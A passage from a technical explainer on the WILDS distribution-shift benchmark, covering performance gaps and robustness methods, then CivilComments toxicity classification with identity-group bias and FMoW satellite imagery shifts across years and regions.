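| iWildCam | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
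| CivilComments | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The gaps in different rows can't be compared directly, because they use different metrics and different baselines. Camelyon17's 22.9-point gap probably comes partly from harder slides at the test hospital. When Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This 11.9-point gap likely underestimates the effect of the shift, since one slide is little to learn from.

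The size of the measured drop also depends on the metric. On iWildCam, macro F1 fell by 16 points, but average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Most of the loss was on uncommon animals, which have little effect on average accuracy. On Py150, the gap was 7.5 points for class and method names but 4.9 points for all code, which includes punctuation and keywords that are the same in every repository.

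### Shifts that did little harm

Koh and colleagues also describe datasets that they examined and left out. One covers pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, under a policy known as stop-and-frisk. The model used 29 features from the officer's form, such as the reason for the stop, to predict whether the person had a weapon. Koh and colleagues set the model's threshold so that it flagged 60% of the people who had weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who had one.

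Precision was 36.2% for white pedestrians, 18.3% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops, so under-representation does not explain the gap. When Koh and colleagues trained a model on the same number of examples, all from Black pedestrians, precision for that group was 13.1%. Precision for the Bronx was also low, at 7.5%, and training only on stops in the Bronx gave 7.4%. Better-matched training data did not help, so the shift did not cause the disparity. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and say that they oppose the policy and any machine-learning version of it.

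Other shifts caused only small drops:

- On BDD100K, a set of photographs taken from cars, a model had to say which of nine kinds of object were present. Accuracy was 87.1% on a mix of day and other times and 89.7% on images without daylight. A model trained on New York images scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California.
- On Amazon reviews, a model trained on reviews up to 2013 was at most 1.1 points less accurate on any later year than one trained on the later years.
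- On reviews from Yelp, a website for rating businesses, average accuracy for new reviewers was 71.5%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 56.0%. But each reviewer had only 25 test reviews, so some would get low scores by chance. A model equally accurate for everyone would score 60.1% at the 10th percentile, which leaves about 4 points to explain.

The Amazon dataset in WILDS uses the same kind of score as Yelp, so some of its 18.1-point gap must also come from chance variation between reviewers.

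How much a shift lowers performance also depends on the task. Earlier studies found that models did worse at night on BDD100K when they had to outline objects or draw boxes around them, which is harder than recognizing that a picture contains a car.

For a different reason, WILDS left out a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA. The dataset showed a performance gap between cell types for one protein, but a model trained on several cell types did worse on those types than separate models trained on one type each. The network or its inputs seemed unable to represent all the cell types at once, and robust training methods could not be expected to fix that.

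WILDS includes only datasets with a large drop in performance, so it can't be used to estimate how common such drops are. Its ten datasets show that ordinary changes of hospital, camera or user can greatly reduce performance, but a model won't necessarily lose 20 points at the next hospital. In some of the excluded datasets, plausible shifts barely reduced performance. Combining the included and excluded datasets doesn't give the rate of large drops either, because Koh and colleagues present the exclusions as examples and not as a complete count.

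### Methods for robustness against ERM

Koh and colleagues trained CORAL, IRM and group DRO as alternatives to ERM, with each camera, hospital or batch as a domain. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features. The table gives OOD scores, with the standard deviation over repeated runs in brackets.

| Method | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | RxRx1 (accuracy) |
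|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.0 (1.3) | 70.3 (6.4) | 29.9 (0.4) |
| CORAL | 32.8 (0.1) | 59.5 (7.7) | 28.4 (0.3) |
| IRM | 15.1 (4.9) | 64.2 (8.1) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| Group DRO | 23.9 (2.1) | 68.4 (7.3) | 23.0 (0.3) |

CORAL's small lead on iWildCam is the only case outside CivilComments in which any of the three methods beat ERM. On CivilComments, the one pure subpopulation shift, all three beat ERM, and group DRO did best. The other results are more striking because Koh and colleagues had kept shifts on which ERM's performance dropped a lot, which left plenty of room for improvement.

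Some of the failures have specific explanations. On OGB-MolPCBA, CORAL and IRM fit the training data poorly, with average precision of 20.0% and 15.9%, compared with 36.1% for ERM. This is probably because many groups of molecules are too small for a method that compares groups. On iWildCam, Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual estimate of IRM's penalty is biased when a domain has few images. RxRx1's batches contain different types of cell, so a method that treats all batches alike may remove differences that matter.

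The tuning also favoured ERM somewhat. Koh and colleagues chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM, reused them for the other methods, and tuned only the penalty weight for CORAL and IRM. For IRM they tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. On Camelyon17 they selected the lowest value they had tried for each method, which suggests that the best penalty was even weaker or zero. With no penalty, both methods reduce to ERM with an equal weight for each domain.

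### Choosing settings on a third set of domains

WILDS provides out-of-distribution (OOD) validation data for choosing settings, drawn from domains that are in neither the training nor the test set. These are 32 other cameras in iWildCam and a fourth hospital in Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues compared choosing settings on this data with choosing them by accuracy on new examples from the training domains. OOD validation gave a higher test score on iWildCam (31.0 against 29.8) and Camelyon17 (70.3% against 65.8%), and made no difference on Amazon, PovertyMap and Py150. The Camelyon17 difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so the evidence for an advantage is modest.

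Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the reverse with DomainBed, where validation on the training domains led to better OOD accuracy. Koh and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, DomainBed's datasets have few domains, which can differ as much as cartoons and photographs, so performance on one domain may be a poor predictor of performance on another. Second, DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out procedure evaluates hyperparameter settings using models trained on fewer domains, whereas WILDS sets its validation domains aside from the start.

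Accuracy on a single validation domain can still be a poor guide to accuracy on the test domain. On Camelyon17, CORAL and IRM both scored 86.2% on the validation hospital, compared with 84.9% for ERM, but on the test hospital they scored about 11 and 6 points lower than ERM. Koh and colleagues had picked the test hospital because its slides looked the most unusual. ERM's accuracy there varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point, and validation accuracy could not reliably identify the runs that did well. Koh and colleagues therefore ask for ten runs on Camelyon17 instead of the usual three.

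### Adding unlabelled data

Hospitals, satellites and camera traps produce far more images than anyone labels. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2021) therefore added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. It left out Py150, because the label is the next piece of code, which is always known, and RxRx1, because experiments of its kind rarely produce unlabelled images. The labelled data and evaluation metrics stayed the same.

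"Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation" tests three families of methods. The first, which includes CORAL and DANN, tries to make features from labelled and unlabelled domains look alike. DANN penalises features that let a second classifier tell the domains apart. The second is self-training, in which a model labels the new examples and learns from those labels. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update the labels continually, while Noisy Student first trains a complete "teacher" model and then uses its labels to train another. SwAV, from the third family, first learns general image features without labels, by assigning altered copies of the same image to the same cluster, and then trains on the labelled data.

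| Method | Camelyon17 accuracy | iWildCam macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, no image alterations | 70.8% | 30.6 |
| ERM | 82.0% | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4% | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 29.0 |
| ERM with true labels for the extra images | | 44.0 |

All rows except the first use random alterations of the training images, such as changes of colour. On Camelyon17 these alone raised ERM's accuracy by 11 points, because changing the colours imitates the differences in how hospitals stain their slides. SwAV added another 9 points with the help of about 600,000 unlabelled images from the test hospital.

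The extra iWildCam images came from 3,215 other cameras, none of them test cameras, and no method beat ERM. But ERM trained with the true labels for those images reached 44.0, so the images contained useful information that the methods failed to extract. Across the eight datasets, only Camelyon17 and FMoW showed clear gains.

An error in the code is an unlikely explanation, because Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on a standard test that trains on photographs and tests on sketches, and all except CORAL beat ERM. They point instead to the methods' reliance on altered images. A photograph of a tumour still shows a tumour after its colours are changed, but molecules and text have no equally well-developed alterations. Cropping a wheat photograph can remove some of the boxes that the model is supposed to find.

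### WILDS in 2025 and 2026

WILDS has changed little since that extension. In July 2026 its home page still listed version 2.0 as the latest update, and in September its *Get started* page listed the same ten datasets. The maintainers write on the WILDS dataset page that they are actively maintaining the suite and welcome new datasets. As of its last check, in April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks software projects, had recorded no code changes after January 2024.

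The leaderboard's main ranking compares training methods that use the default networks and no outside data. Other entries, such as larger networks or models with extra pretraining, go in a second ranking. The distinction matters because outside data and larger networks have produced some of the best scores. In Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, an automatically compiled list of published results, a 2022 method with a large vision network ranks first with a macro F1 of 46. Plain ERM on a network of similar size scores 41.4, and CORAL combined with a newer technique scores 34.6. The gains from large networks do not by themselves show greater robustness, since a better network would probably also raise the ID score, which Koh and colleagues measured at 47.0 with a smaller network.

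On Camelyon17, Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists a 2024 method first at 95.4% and ERM modified for this particular shift at 92.1%. The newest results plotted on the two lists date from August 2023 and July 2024, so the lists don't show how current models perform. These dates and the unchanged code suggest that by 2026 researchers used WILDS mainly as a fixed collection of datasets to download, and less as a running competition.

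## CivilComments: toxicity classifiers and mentions of identity

CivilComments is the one WILDS dataset with a pure subpopulation shift. The task is to classify comments on online articles as toxic or non-toxic, and the misleading cue is the mention of a demographic group, as in Bell and Wang's example of toxicity filters. Earlier studies had found that toxicity classifiers learn this cue, so they may flag a harmless comment because it mentions Muslims or Black people.

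### The comments and the 16 groups

Google's Conversation AI team built the original dataset from the Civil Comments platform, and Koh and colleagues adapted 448,000 of its comments for WILDS. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and the majority vote set its label. Crowdworkers also labeled the identities each comment mentions, again by majority vote. Koh and colleagues evaluate models on eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. They merged rarer labels, such as Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist, to make the groups large enough to measure.

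They then assigned whole articles at random to the training set (269,038 comments), the validation set (45,180) and the test set (133,782). All comments on one article are in the same set, so the model is not tested on discussions that partly appeared in its training data. Because the assignment is random, the test comments have nearly the same mix of identities and labels as the training comments. The shift comes only from scoring each group separately.

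Each identity forms two groups, one of toxic and one of non-toxic comments.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic test comments | Toxic test comments | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% |
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% |
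| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% |

The 16 groups overlap, since a comment about Black women counts under both "Black" and "female". They also leave out comments that mention no identity, which make up about 60% of the training set.

Splitting each identity's comments by label shows which kind of error a model makes. Suppose two identities are each mentioned in 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic comments. A model misses 20 of the toxic comments that mention the first identity, wrongly flags 20 of the non-toxic comments that mention the second, and makes no other errors. Its accuracy is 80% for both identities, but only 60% on toxic comments that mention the first and on non-toxic comments that mention the second. The worst-group score is the lowest of the true positive rates (the share of toxic comments caught) and true negative rates (the share of non-toxic comments left unflagged) across the eight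 identities.

The misleading cue is much weaker here than in Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues found that 16.4% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. Most comments that mention an identity are still harmless, so a classifier given only whether a comment mentions one would get the highest average accuracy by labeling every comment non-toxic. Its average accuracy would be about 89% and its worst-group accuracy 0%.

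### How much class balancing explains

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, five times with each method. Some methods used four training groups, one for each combination of the label and whether the comment mentions Black people. The standard deviation over the five runs is in brackets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% (3.6) |
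| Balanced by label | 89.8% | 69.2% (0.9) |
| Group DRO, by label | 90.2% | 69.1% (1.8) |
| Balanced by label and Black identity | 89.2% | 66.2% (1.2) |
| CORAL, by label and Black identity | 88.7% | 65.6% (1.3) |
| IRM, by label and Black identity | 88.8% | 66.3% (2.1) |
| Group DRO, by label and Black identity | 89.9% | 70.0% (2.0) |

ERM's 92.2% accuracy is only about 3 points better than calling every comment non-toxic. It was less accurate on toxic comments, and correctly classified 57.4% of those that mention other religions.

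When Koh and colleagues drew toxic and non-toxic comments equally often in training, without using any identity labels, worst-group accuracy rose by 13.2 points over ERM (second row of the table). The best method, which also used the Black identity labels, gained 14.0 points over ERM. The extra 0.8 points are less than the standard deviation between its runs.

In the ideal case, balancing only moves the threshold at which a model flags a comment. Let $\pi$ be the toxic share of the training comments and $p$ the probability that a particular comment is toxic. Drawing the two classes equally often changes the odds to

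$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The balanced model flags a comment when $p'$ is above 0.5, which is the same as $p>\pi$. Since 11.3% of the training comments are toxic, it flags a comment when the probability of toxicity is above 11.3%, whereas the threshold for ERM is 50%. It catches more toxic comments but also wrongly flags more non-toxic ones, which is why average accuracy falls.

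CORAL and IRM also beat ERM, but both sampled equally from the four groups, and the table shows that they did no better than the same sampling without their penalties. When Koh and colleagues tuned the penalty strength for each method, they selected the weakest one they tried.

Two later studies also suggest that balance matters, though they allow identity a larger role. Idrissi and colleagues got 61.3% for ERM, 67.5% for class reweighting and 72.0% for reweighting by label and identity together, so class balance accounts for 6.2 of the 10.7 points gained. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, both in the data used to train the whole network and in the separate data used to retrain its last layer. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining data was better balanced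 than the original training data. On CivilComments, the correlation between worst-group accuracy after retraining and that of ERM at the same ratio was above 0.9.

Even so, balancing by label closes less than half of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which falls from 36.2 points for ERM to 20.6 points.

### The identity effect that remains

Balancing the classes also raises the proportion of toxic comments among those that mention an identity. In the training data, 58% of toxic comments mention an identity, against 38% of non-toxic ones, so once both classes have equal weight, about 61% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic. For comments that mention Black people, the share rises from 31% to 78%, and for those that mention Christians, from 9% to 44%. A mention alone can therefore justify a flag, which it never could under ERM. Balancing by label and identity together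 removes this cue, which may explain the extra points that Idrissi and colleagues gained.

The per-group accuracies of Koh and colleagues' group DRO model, trained to balance the two labels, fit this explanation. The last column below can be calculated from these accuracies and the group sizes.

| Identity mentioned | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments | Share of flagged comments that are toxic |
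|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% | 49% |
| Female | 90.0% | 73.7% | 54% |
| Other religions | 87.4% | 72.0% | 50% |
| Male | 88.4% | 75.1% | 54% |
| Muslim | 80.7% | 72.1% | 53% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% | 54% |
| White | 73.4% | 78.8% | 54% |
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% | 57% |

The rows are in order of increasing toxic share, as in the first table, and accuracy on non-toxic comments falls almost steadily down the column. The model wrongly flags 27.8% of non-toxic comments that mention Black people, nearly four times the rate for those that mention Christians (7.4%). It also catches a larger share of the toxic comments that mention Black people. Its lowest accuracy, 69.2%, is on toxic comments that mention Christians, the identity with the smallest toxic share. A model that treats a mention of an identity as evidence for or against toxicity would produce this pattern of errors.

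The last column complicates the judgement, because the toxic share of flagged comments differs by only 8 points across identities. A moderator who reviewed the model's flags would see about the same proportion of mistakes for every identity, yet the model would flag harmless comments about Black people far more often. Koh and colleagues make the related point that equal error rates need not mean equal treatment when groups differ in how hard they are to classify.

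WILDS grouped comments by toxicity label and whether they mention Black people because, of the eight identities, Black had the lowest accuracy on non-toxic comments. Methods that used this grouping did slightly better on the Black groups but worse on some others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Group DRO with all 512 combinations of the label and the eight identities performed about the same as the versions in the table.

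### What limits the score

Some of the remaining gap may not come from misleading cues. Comments that mention some groups may be harder to judge, and annotators may disagree about them more often. Koh and colleagues could not run a test-to-test comparison, which would train a model on comments mentioning one identity alone, because fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, too few to train an accurate model. As a result, nobody knows what worst-group accuracy a model without identity bias would reach.

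The labels are open to dispute. Under majority vote, a comment that six of ten people found toxic gets the same label as one that all ten did. Disputed labels are also a problem for methods that concentrate on the examples a model gets wrong, since a mislabelled comment looks like a hard one. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by flipping 10% of the training labels in Waterbirds, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%. They did not repeat the test on CivilComments, where disagreement between annotators may be less random than the flips.

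The identity labels record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. Koh and colleagues chose mentions because anonymous comments often lack information about their authors. A good score shows that a model does not treat mentions of Black people as toxic, but not that it treats Black writers fairly. Koh and colleagues list language tools, including commercial ones, that work less well on African-American Vernacular English, and a toxicity classifier could have the same fault without any effect on this score.

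Most of the comments also date from a single year, so the dataset cannot measure how well a model performs as insults and topics change. Koh and colleagues consider such changes important in practice.

Worst-group accuracy gives equal weight to missed toxic comments and false alarms, so a low score can come from either. A site may care more about missed abuse if human reviewers check every flagged comment, and more about false alarms if it deletes flagged comments automatically. ERM's 56.0% seems to come mainly from missed toxicity, but the CivilComments model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a paper on auditing subgroups, scored 44.0% because it flagged more than half of the harmless comments that mention Black people.

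The original competition on this data used a more complex score, based partly on how well a model ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones within each identity. Koh and colleagues replaced it because a ranking score assumes that a site could set a separate threshold for each identity. They also cite a study in which a classifier that could decline to answer when unsure did even worse on minority groups, so sending uncertain comments to human moderators is not a simple remedy.

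### Four groups, 16 groups or 72

Later papers often report "CivilComments worst-group accuracy" over different sets of groups. Hill and colleagues merge all identities into one attribute, which leaves four groups: toxic or not, with or without an identity mention. They list Idrissi and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues among those who did the same, and name three other papers that kept the identities separate. Both versions use the WILDS split, so readers can't tell them apart by the number of comments.

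The choice of grouping can change the score by several points. Pooling the per-group accuracies in the table above over identities gives about 75% accuracy on toxic comments that mention an identity and 86% on non-toxic ones. The model's lowest identity score would then rise from 69% to 75% with the same predictions. The four-group version also adds a group that the 16 groups lack, toxic comments that mention no identity. A model may well miss more of these, because toxicity is rarer among comments that mention no identity, so the final score could rise or fall.

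Training groups can also differ from test groups. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) trains on four groups formed from toxicity and the Black identity but evaluates on all 16. Its results can be compared fairly with other 16-group results, though its "four groups" are not the same as Hill and colleagues'. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) evaluates on 72 groups, adding to the usual 16 every pair of identities with each label, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians. Adding groups can lower worst-group accuracy but cannot raise it, and Koh and colleagues warn that accuracy on such combinations is hard to estimate because many are rare.

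Yang and colleagues use another version of CivilComments, with 148,304 training and 71,854 test comments. These totals are exactly the sums of the 16 group sizes, so Yang and colleagues seem to count a comment once for each identity it mentions and to drop comments that mention none. Calling every comment non-toxic would be about 82% accurate on their test set, compared with about 89% in WILDS. An average accuracy of 85% can therefore be ordinary in their version but poor in the original.

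### Results up to 2026

Progress on the 16 groups has been slow since 2021. In October 2026, Jo and colleagues compared a new method, POTER, with older ones. POTER gives more weight to training comments that resemble a small reference set built from validation comments with known groups. All the methods below used BERT or a close relative, and all except ERM need group labels at least for validation.

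| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO | 69.0% | 89.9% |
| POTER | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| GIC | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| LISA | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| LEIA | 72.9% | 90.9% |

LISA trains on blends of two examples that either share a label but differ in the misleading attribute, or share the attribute but differ in label. GIC first trains a classifier to guess the missing group labels. The best score is only 2.9 points above the 2021 group DRO result, and the top three methods are within half a point of one another.

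LEIA comes from Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, who have since renamed it MARLA. It starts from the idea that a model's mistakes lie along a few directions among its internal features, and it corrects the model only along those:

1. Train a model with ERM on 80% of the training data.
2. Run it on the other 20%, and weight each comment by $\exp(\gamma(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label and $\gamma$ sets how strongly mistakes count.
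3. Find the few directions in which the features of the weighted comments vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the model's output that can use only these directions.

The training needs no identity labels, but the choice of settings may use them. Gourabathina and colleagues tested three situations:

| Identity labels for choosing settings | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All identities | 72.9% |
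| Only Muslim | 65.2% |
| Only Black | 66.1% |
| Only LGBTQ | 66.8% |
| None | 71.6% |

Without identity labels, they chose settings by accuracy on the worse-performing class, toxic or non-toxic. This did nearly as well as full knowledge of the groups, as expected if class balance matters most. Tuning for a single identity did worse than tuning for none. Similarly, Koh and colleagues found that focusing on the Black groups lowered accuracy on others.

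The comparison with ERM is less reliable. The ERM baseline has a worst-group accuracy of 63.2% and an average of 85.4% in the tests without identity labels, but 48.0% and 92.3% in the tests with one known identity. These averages match the two versions of the dataset described above, so the paper probably uses both. MARLA's averages, between 89.5% and 91.4%, seem to come from the original WILDS version. Its 8.4-point lead over the 63.2% baseline may therefore be based on results from different versions of the dataset.

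As on Waterbirds, networks seem to hold more useful information than these scores suggest. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports 55.5% for ERM and 69.5% for group DRO. Retraining only the ERM model's last layer, on extra data in which the misleading link did not hold, raised its score to 77.3%. The paper's own method for learning richer features also scored 77.3% after the same retraining, and 71.3% when combined with group DRO without the extra data.

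Large language models can also classify comments, with only a written instruction and no training on the dataset. The imbalance of the CivilComments training set then has no direct effect on them, so an identity effect would have to come from their earlier training or from the instruction. Many of these models are closed, meaning that users can send text and receive answers but cannot retrain them. Group DRO and reweighting are then impossible. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) adjusts the model's outputs afterwards instead, and measures the remaining bias on CivilComments by religion. Its measure is the largest difference in false alarm rates between any two sets of religions:

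$$V=\max_{I,J}\ \big|\,P(\text{flagged}\mid \text{mentions all of } I,\ \text{non-toxic})-P(\text{flagged}\mid \text{mentions all of } J,\ \text{non-toxic})\,\big|$$

Here $I$ and $J$ can each be one religion or several, so a comment about both Christians and Jews counts towards the pair and towards each religion. Because some combinations are rare and their rates unreliable, the paper's CivilComments results use a version that gives small groups less weight.

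For Koh and colleagues' group DRO model, the gap between individual religious categories would be 11.9 points, from a false alarm rate of 19.3% on comments that mention Muslims to 7.4% on those that mention Christians. This gap is not comparable with worst-group accuracy because it ignores missed toxicity. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a gap of zero but a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

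## FMoW: satellite images across years and regions

FMoW is the satellite dataset in WILDS. Its test images are newer than its training images, whereas the training and test comments in CivilComments have nearly the same make-up. Koh and colleagues also score each region of the world separately. The model assigns each satellite image to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as shopping mall, road bridge or single-unit housing. Governments and aid organisations could use such models to track deforestation, population or crops, but the models would have to work on next year's images, including those from countries with few labelled examples.

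### Old images for training, new images for testing

The images come from Functional Map of the World, a 2018 collection of over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries. WILDS lists 523,846 images, the size of the original colour version. *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) gives a total of only 141,696 for the official splits. In the original task, a model was given a series of images of each place. Koh and colleagues treat each image as a separate example and shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels, though the originals can be thousands of pixels wide.

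The table shows the splits and the accuracy of an ERM model on each. The model is a DenseNet-121 image network pretrained on ImageNet, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Set | Years | Images | Average accuracy | Worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2013 | 76,863 | | |
| ID validation | 2002–2013 | 11,483 | 61.2% | 59.2% |
| ID test | 2002–2013 | 11,327 | 59.7% | 58.3% |
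| OOD validation | 2013–2016 | 19,915 | 59.5% | 48.9% |
| OOD test | 2016–2018 | 22,108 | 53.0% | 32.3% |

The training, validation and test sets show different places, so a model cannot score well by remembering a location. The training set has no images from the test years, which makes the task one of domain generalisation across time. It also involves subpopulation shift across regions, because every set includes images from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania.

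Average accuracy fell by 6.7 points from the ID test set to the OOD test set, and worst-region accuracy fell by 26.0 points. On images from 2013–2016, average accuracy was about the same as on the ID test set, but worst-region accuracy was already about 10 points lower. On images from 2017, the last year in the test data, average accuracy was 48.1%.

Later papers sometimes calculate these figures differently. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) measures the drop from ID validation accuracy, which for this model would give 8.2 points instead of 6.7. Its regional average weights all five regions equally and would be 51.6%, compared with 53.0% when every image counts equally. Like the WILDS software, it excludes images with the region label "Other" from the worst-region score.

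### The fall in Africa

| Region | ERM, 2002–2013 test images | ERM, 2016–2018 test images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |

Africa was one of the two regions where the model did best on the earlier images, but it was the worst by 23 points on the later ones. Accuracy there fell by almost 37 points. The drop in worst-region accuracy was smaller, at 26 points, because it compares Africa's score on the later images with the lowest scores on the earlier ones, which came from Europe and Asia.

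The 69.1% score for Africa is less certain than the others. The dataset has far fewer images from Africa and Oceania than from elsewhere, and the score had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across the three runs. But an error of several points would still be small compared with the drop in accuracy.

In the table, the model's accuracy on the later images was about 55.6% in each of the three largest regions, so the overall average of 53.0% implies that roughly 11% of those images show Africa. If the model had done as well there as in the large regions, average accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points instead of 6.7.

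Neither the year nor the region alone produces a gap of this size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, saw the same pattern in a similar DenseNet. The model's performance varied little between years or between regions, but substantially between combinations of region and year.

### How much is due to harder images

Later African images might be harder for any model. Koh and colleagues tested this with a mixed-to-test comparison, keeping the number of training images the same but taking half of them from 2013–2018.

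| Training images | ID average | OOD average | 2017 average | OOD worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from 2002–2013 | 59.7% | 53.0% | 48.1% | 32.3% |
| Half from 2013–2018 | 59.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 48.6% |

Training on newer images raised worst-region accuracy by 16.3 points, recovering most of the 26-point drop. Koh and colleagues conclude that the shift, rather than the difficulty of the later images, causes most of the loss.

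That conclusion is weaker for Africa alone. If Africa is still the worst region for the mixed model, the model's accuracy there is 48.6%, about 20 points below the original model's 69.1% on earlier African images. The shift would then explain less than half of Africa's 37-point fall. Either the later African images are harder, or the newer half of the mixed training set still contains too few African images to learn from.

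### What might have changed

A shortage of African training images cannot be the whole explanation. Africa has the second-smallest number of training examples, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes, but Oceania has even fewer. Accuracy in Oceania fell by 11 points but remained the highest of the five regions. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and roads in Oceania look more like those in regions with plenty of data.

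The decline in accuracy over time does not seem to come from new satellites. WorldView-3, whose sensor came into use in 2014, supplied images only for the later years, but Koh and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp change when the sensor arrived. To explain the regional gap, a new sensor would also have to affect African images much more than the rest.

There is better evidence for a change in the mix of categories. A region's accuracy depends most on its common categories, so it can fall when difficult categories become more common, even if the model does just as well on every category. Koh and colleagues found that African images include far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes than images from elsewhere. Li and colleagues also found many single-unit and multi-unit residential images in the later African data, and large differences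 in error rates between categories.

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) varied the shares of land-use categories in one test while keeping the regions fixed, and varied the share of African images in another while keeping the categories fixed. Accuracy at recognising land use changed less in the second test. This fits the idea that African images are difficult mainly because of their mix of categories, although the experiment did not track how African images change over time.

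A different mix of categories could explain the fall only if it arose recently, because the model did well on Africa's earlier images. The change would also have to be large. A hypothetical model that is 15% accurate on housing and 75% accurate on everything else would fall from 69% to 32% accuracy only if the share of housing rose from 10% to about 71%. Koh and colleagues saw no comparably large change in categories worldwide between the two periods, but a change within Africa could be hard to see in worldwide totals.

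Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may also have changed more than other regions between 2002 and 2018. New kinds of buildings or settlements would then look unfamiliar to a model trained on older images. They did not test this hypothesis.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) provides indirect evidence by dividing the fall in average accuracy into three parts. It compares each period with a set of images whose features (the numbers a network computes from an image) are common in both periods. The first part of the fall comes from familiar but difficult images becoming more common. The second comes from a change in how features relate to labels, so that similar-looking images now have different labels. The third comes from images of a kind that was rare or absent in training.

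| Source of the fall in accuracy | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| More of the difficult but familiar images | 2.82 points | 0.25 points |
| Changed link between features and labels | −0.04 points | 5.29 points |
| Images rare or absent in training | 4.62 points | 1.49 points |
| Total | 7.40 points | 7.03 points |

For ERM, the largest part of the fall came from unfamiliar images, and almost none came from a changed link between features and labels. This pattern would fit a change in the ground, the buildings or the way satellites photograph them. But the figures combine all regions, so they may not describe Africa, which contributes only about a ninth of the later images.

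As the DANN column shows, penalizing features that differ between the two periods greatly reduced the loss from unfamiliar images. The total loss stayed about the same, however, because images with similar features now had different labels in the two periods.

### CORAL, IRM and group DRO

Koh and colleagues also trained the three alternatives to ERM that they had tried on the other datasets.

| Method | ID average | OOD average | OOD worst region |
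|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.7% | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| CORAL | 57.2% | 50.5% | 31.7% |
| IRM | 57.7% | 50.8% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 59.4% | 52.1% | 30.8% |

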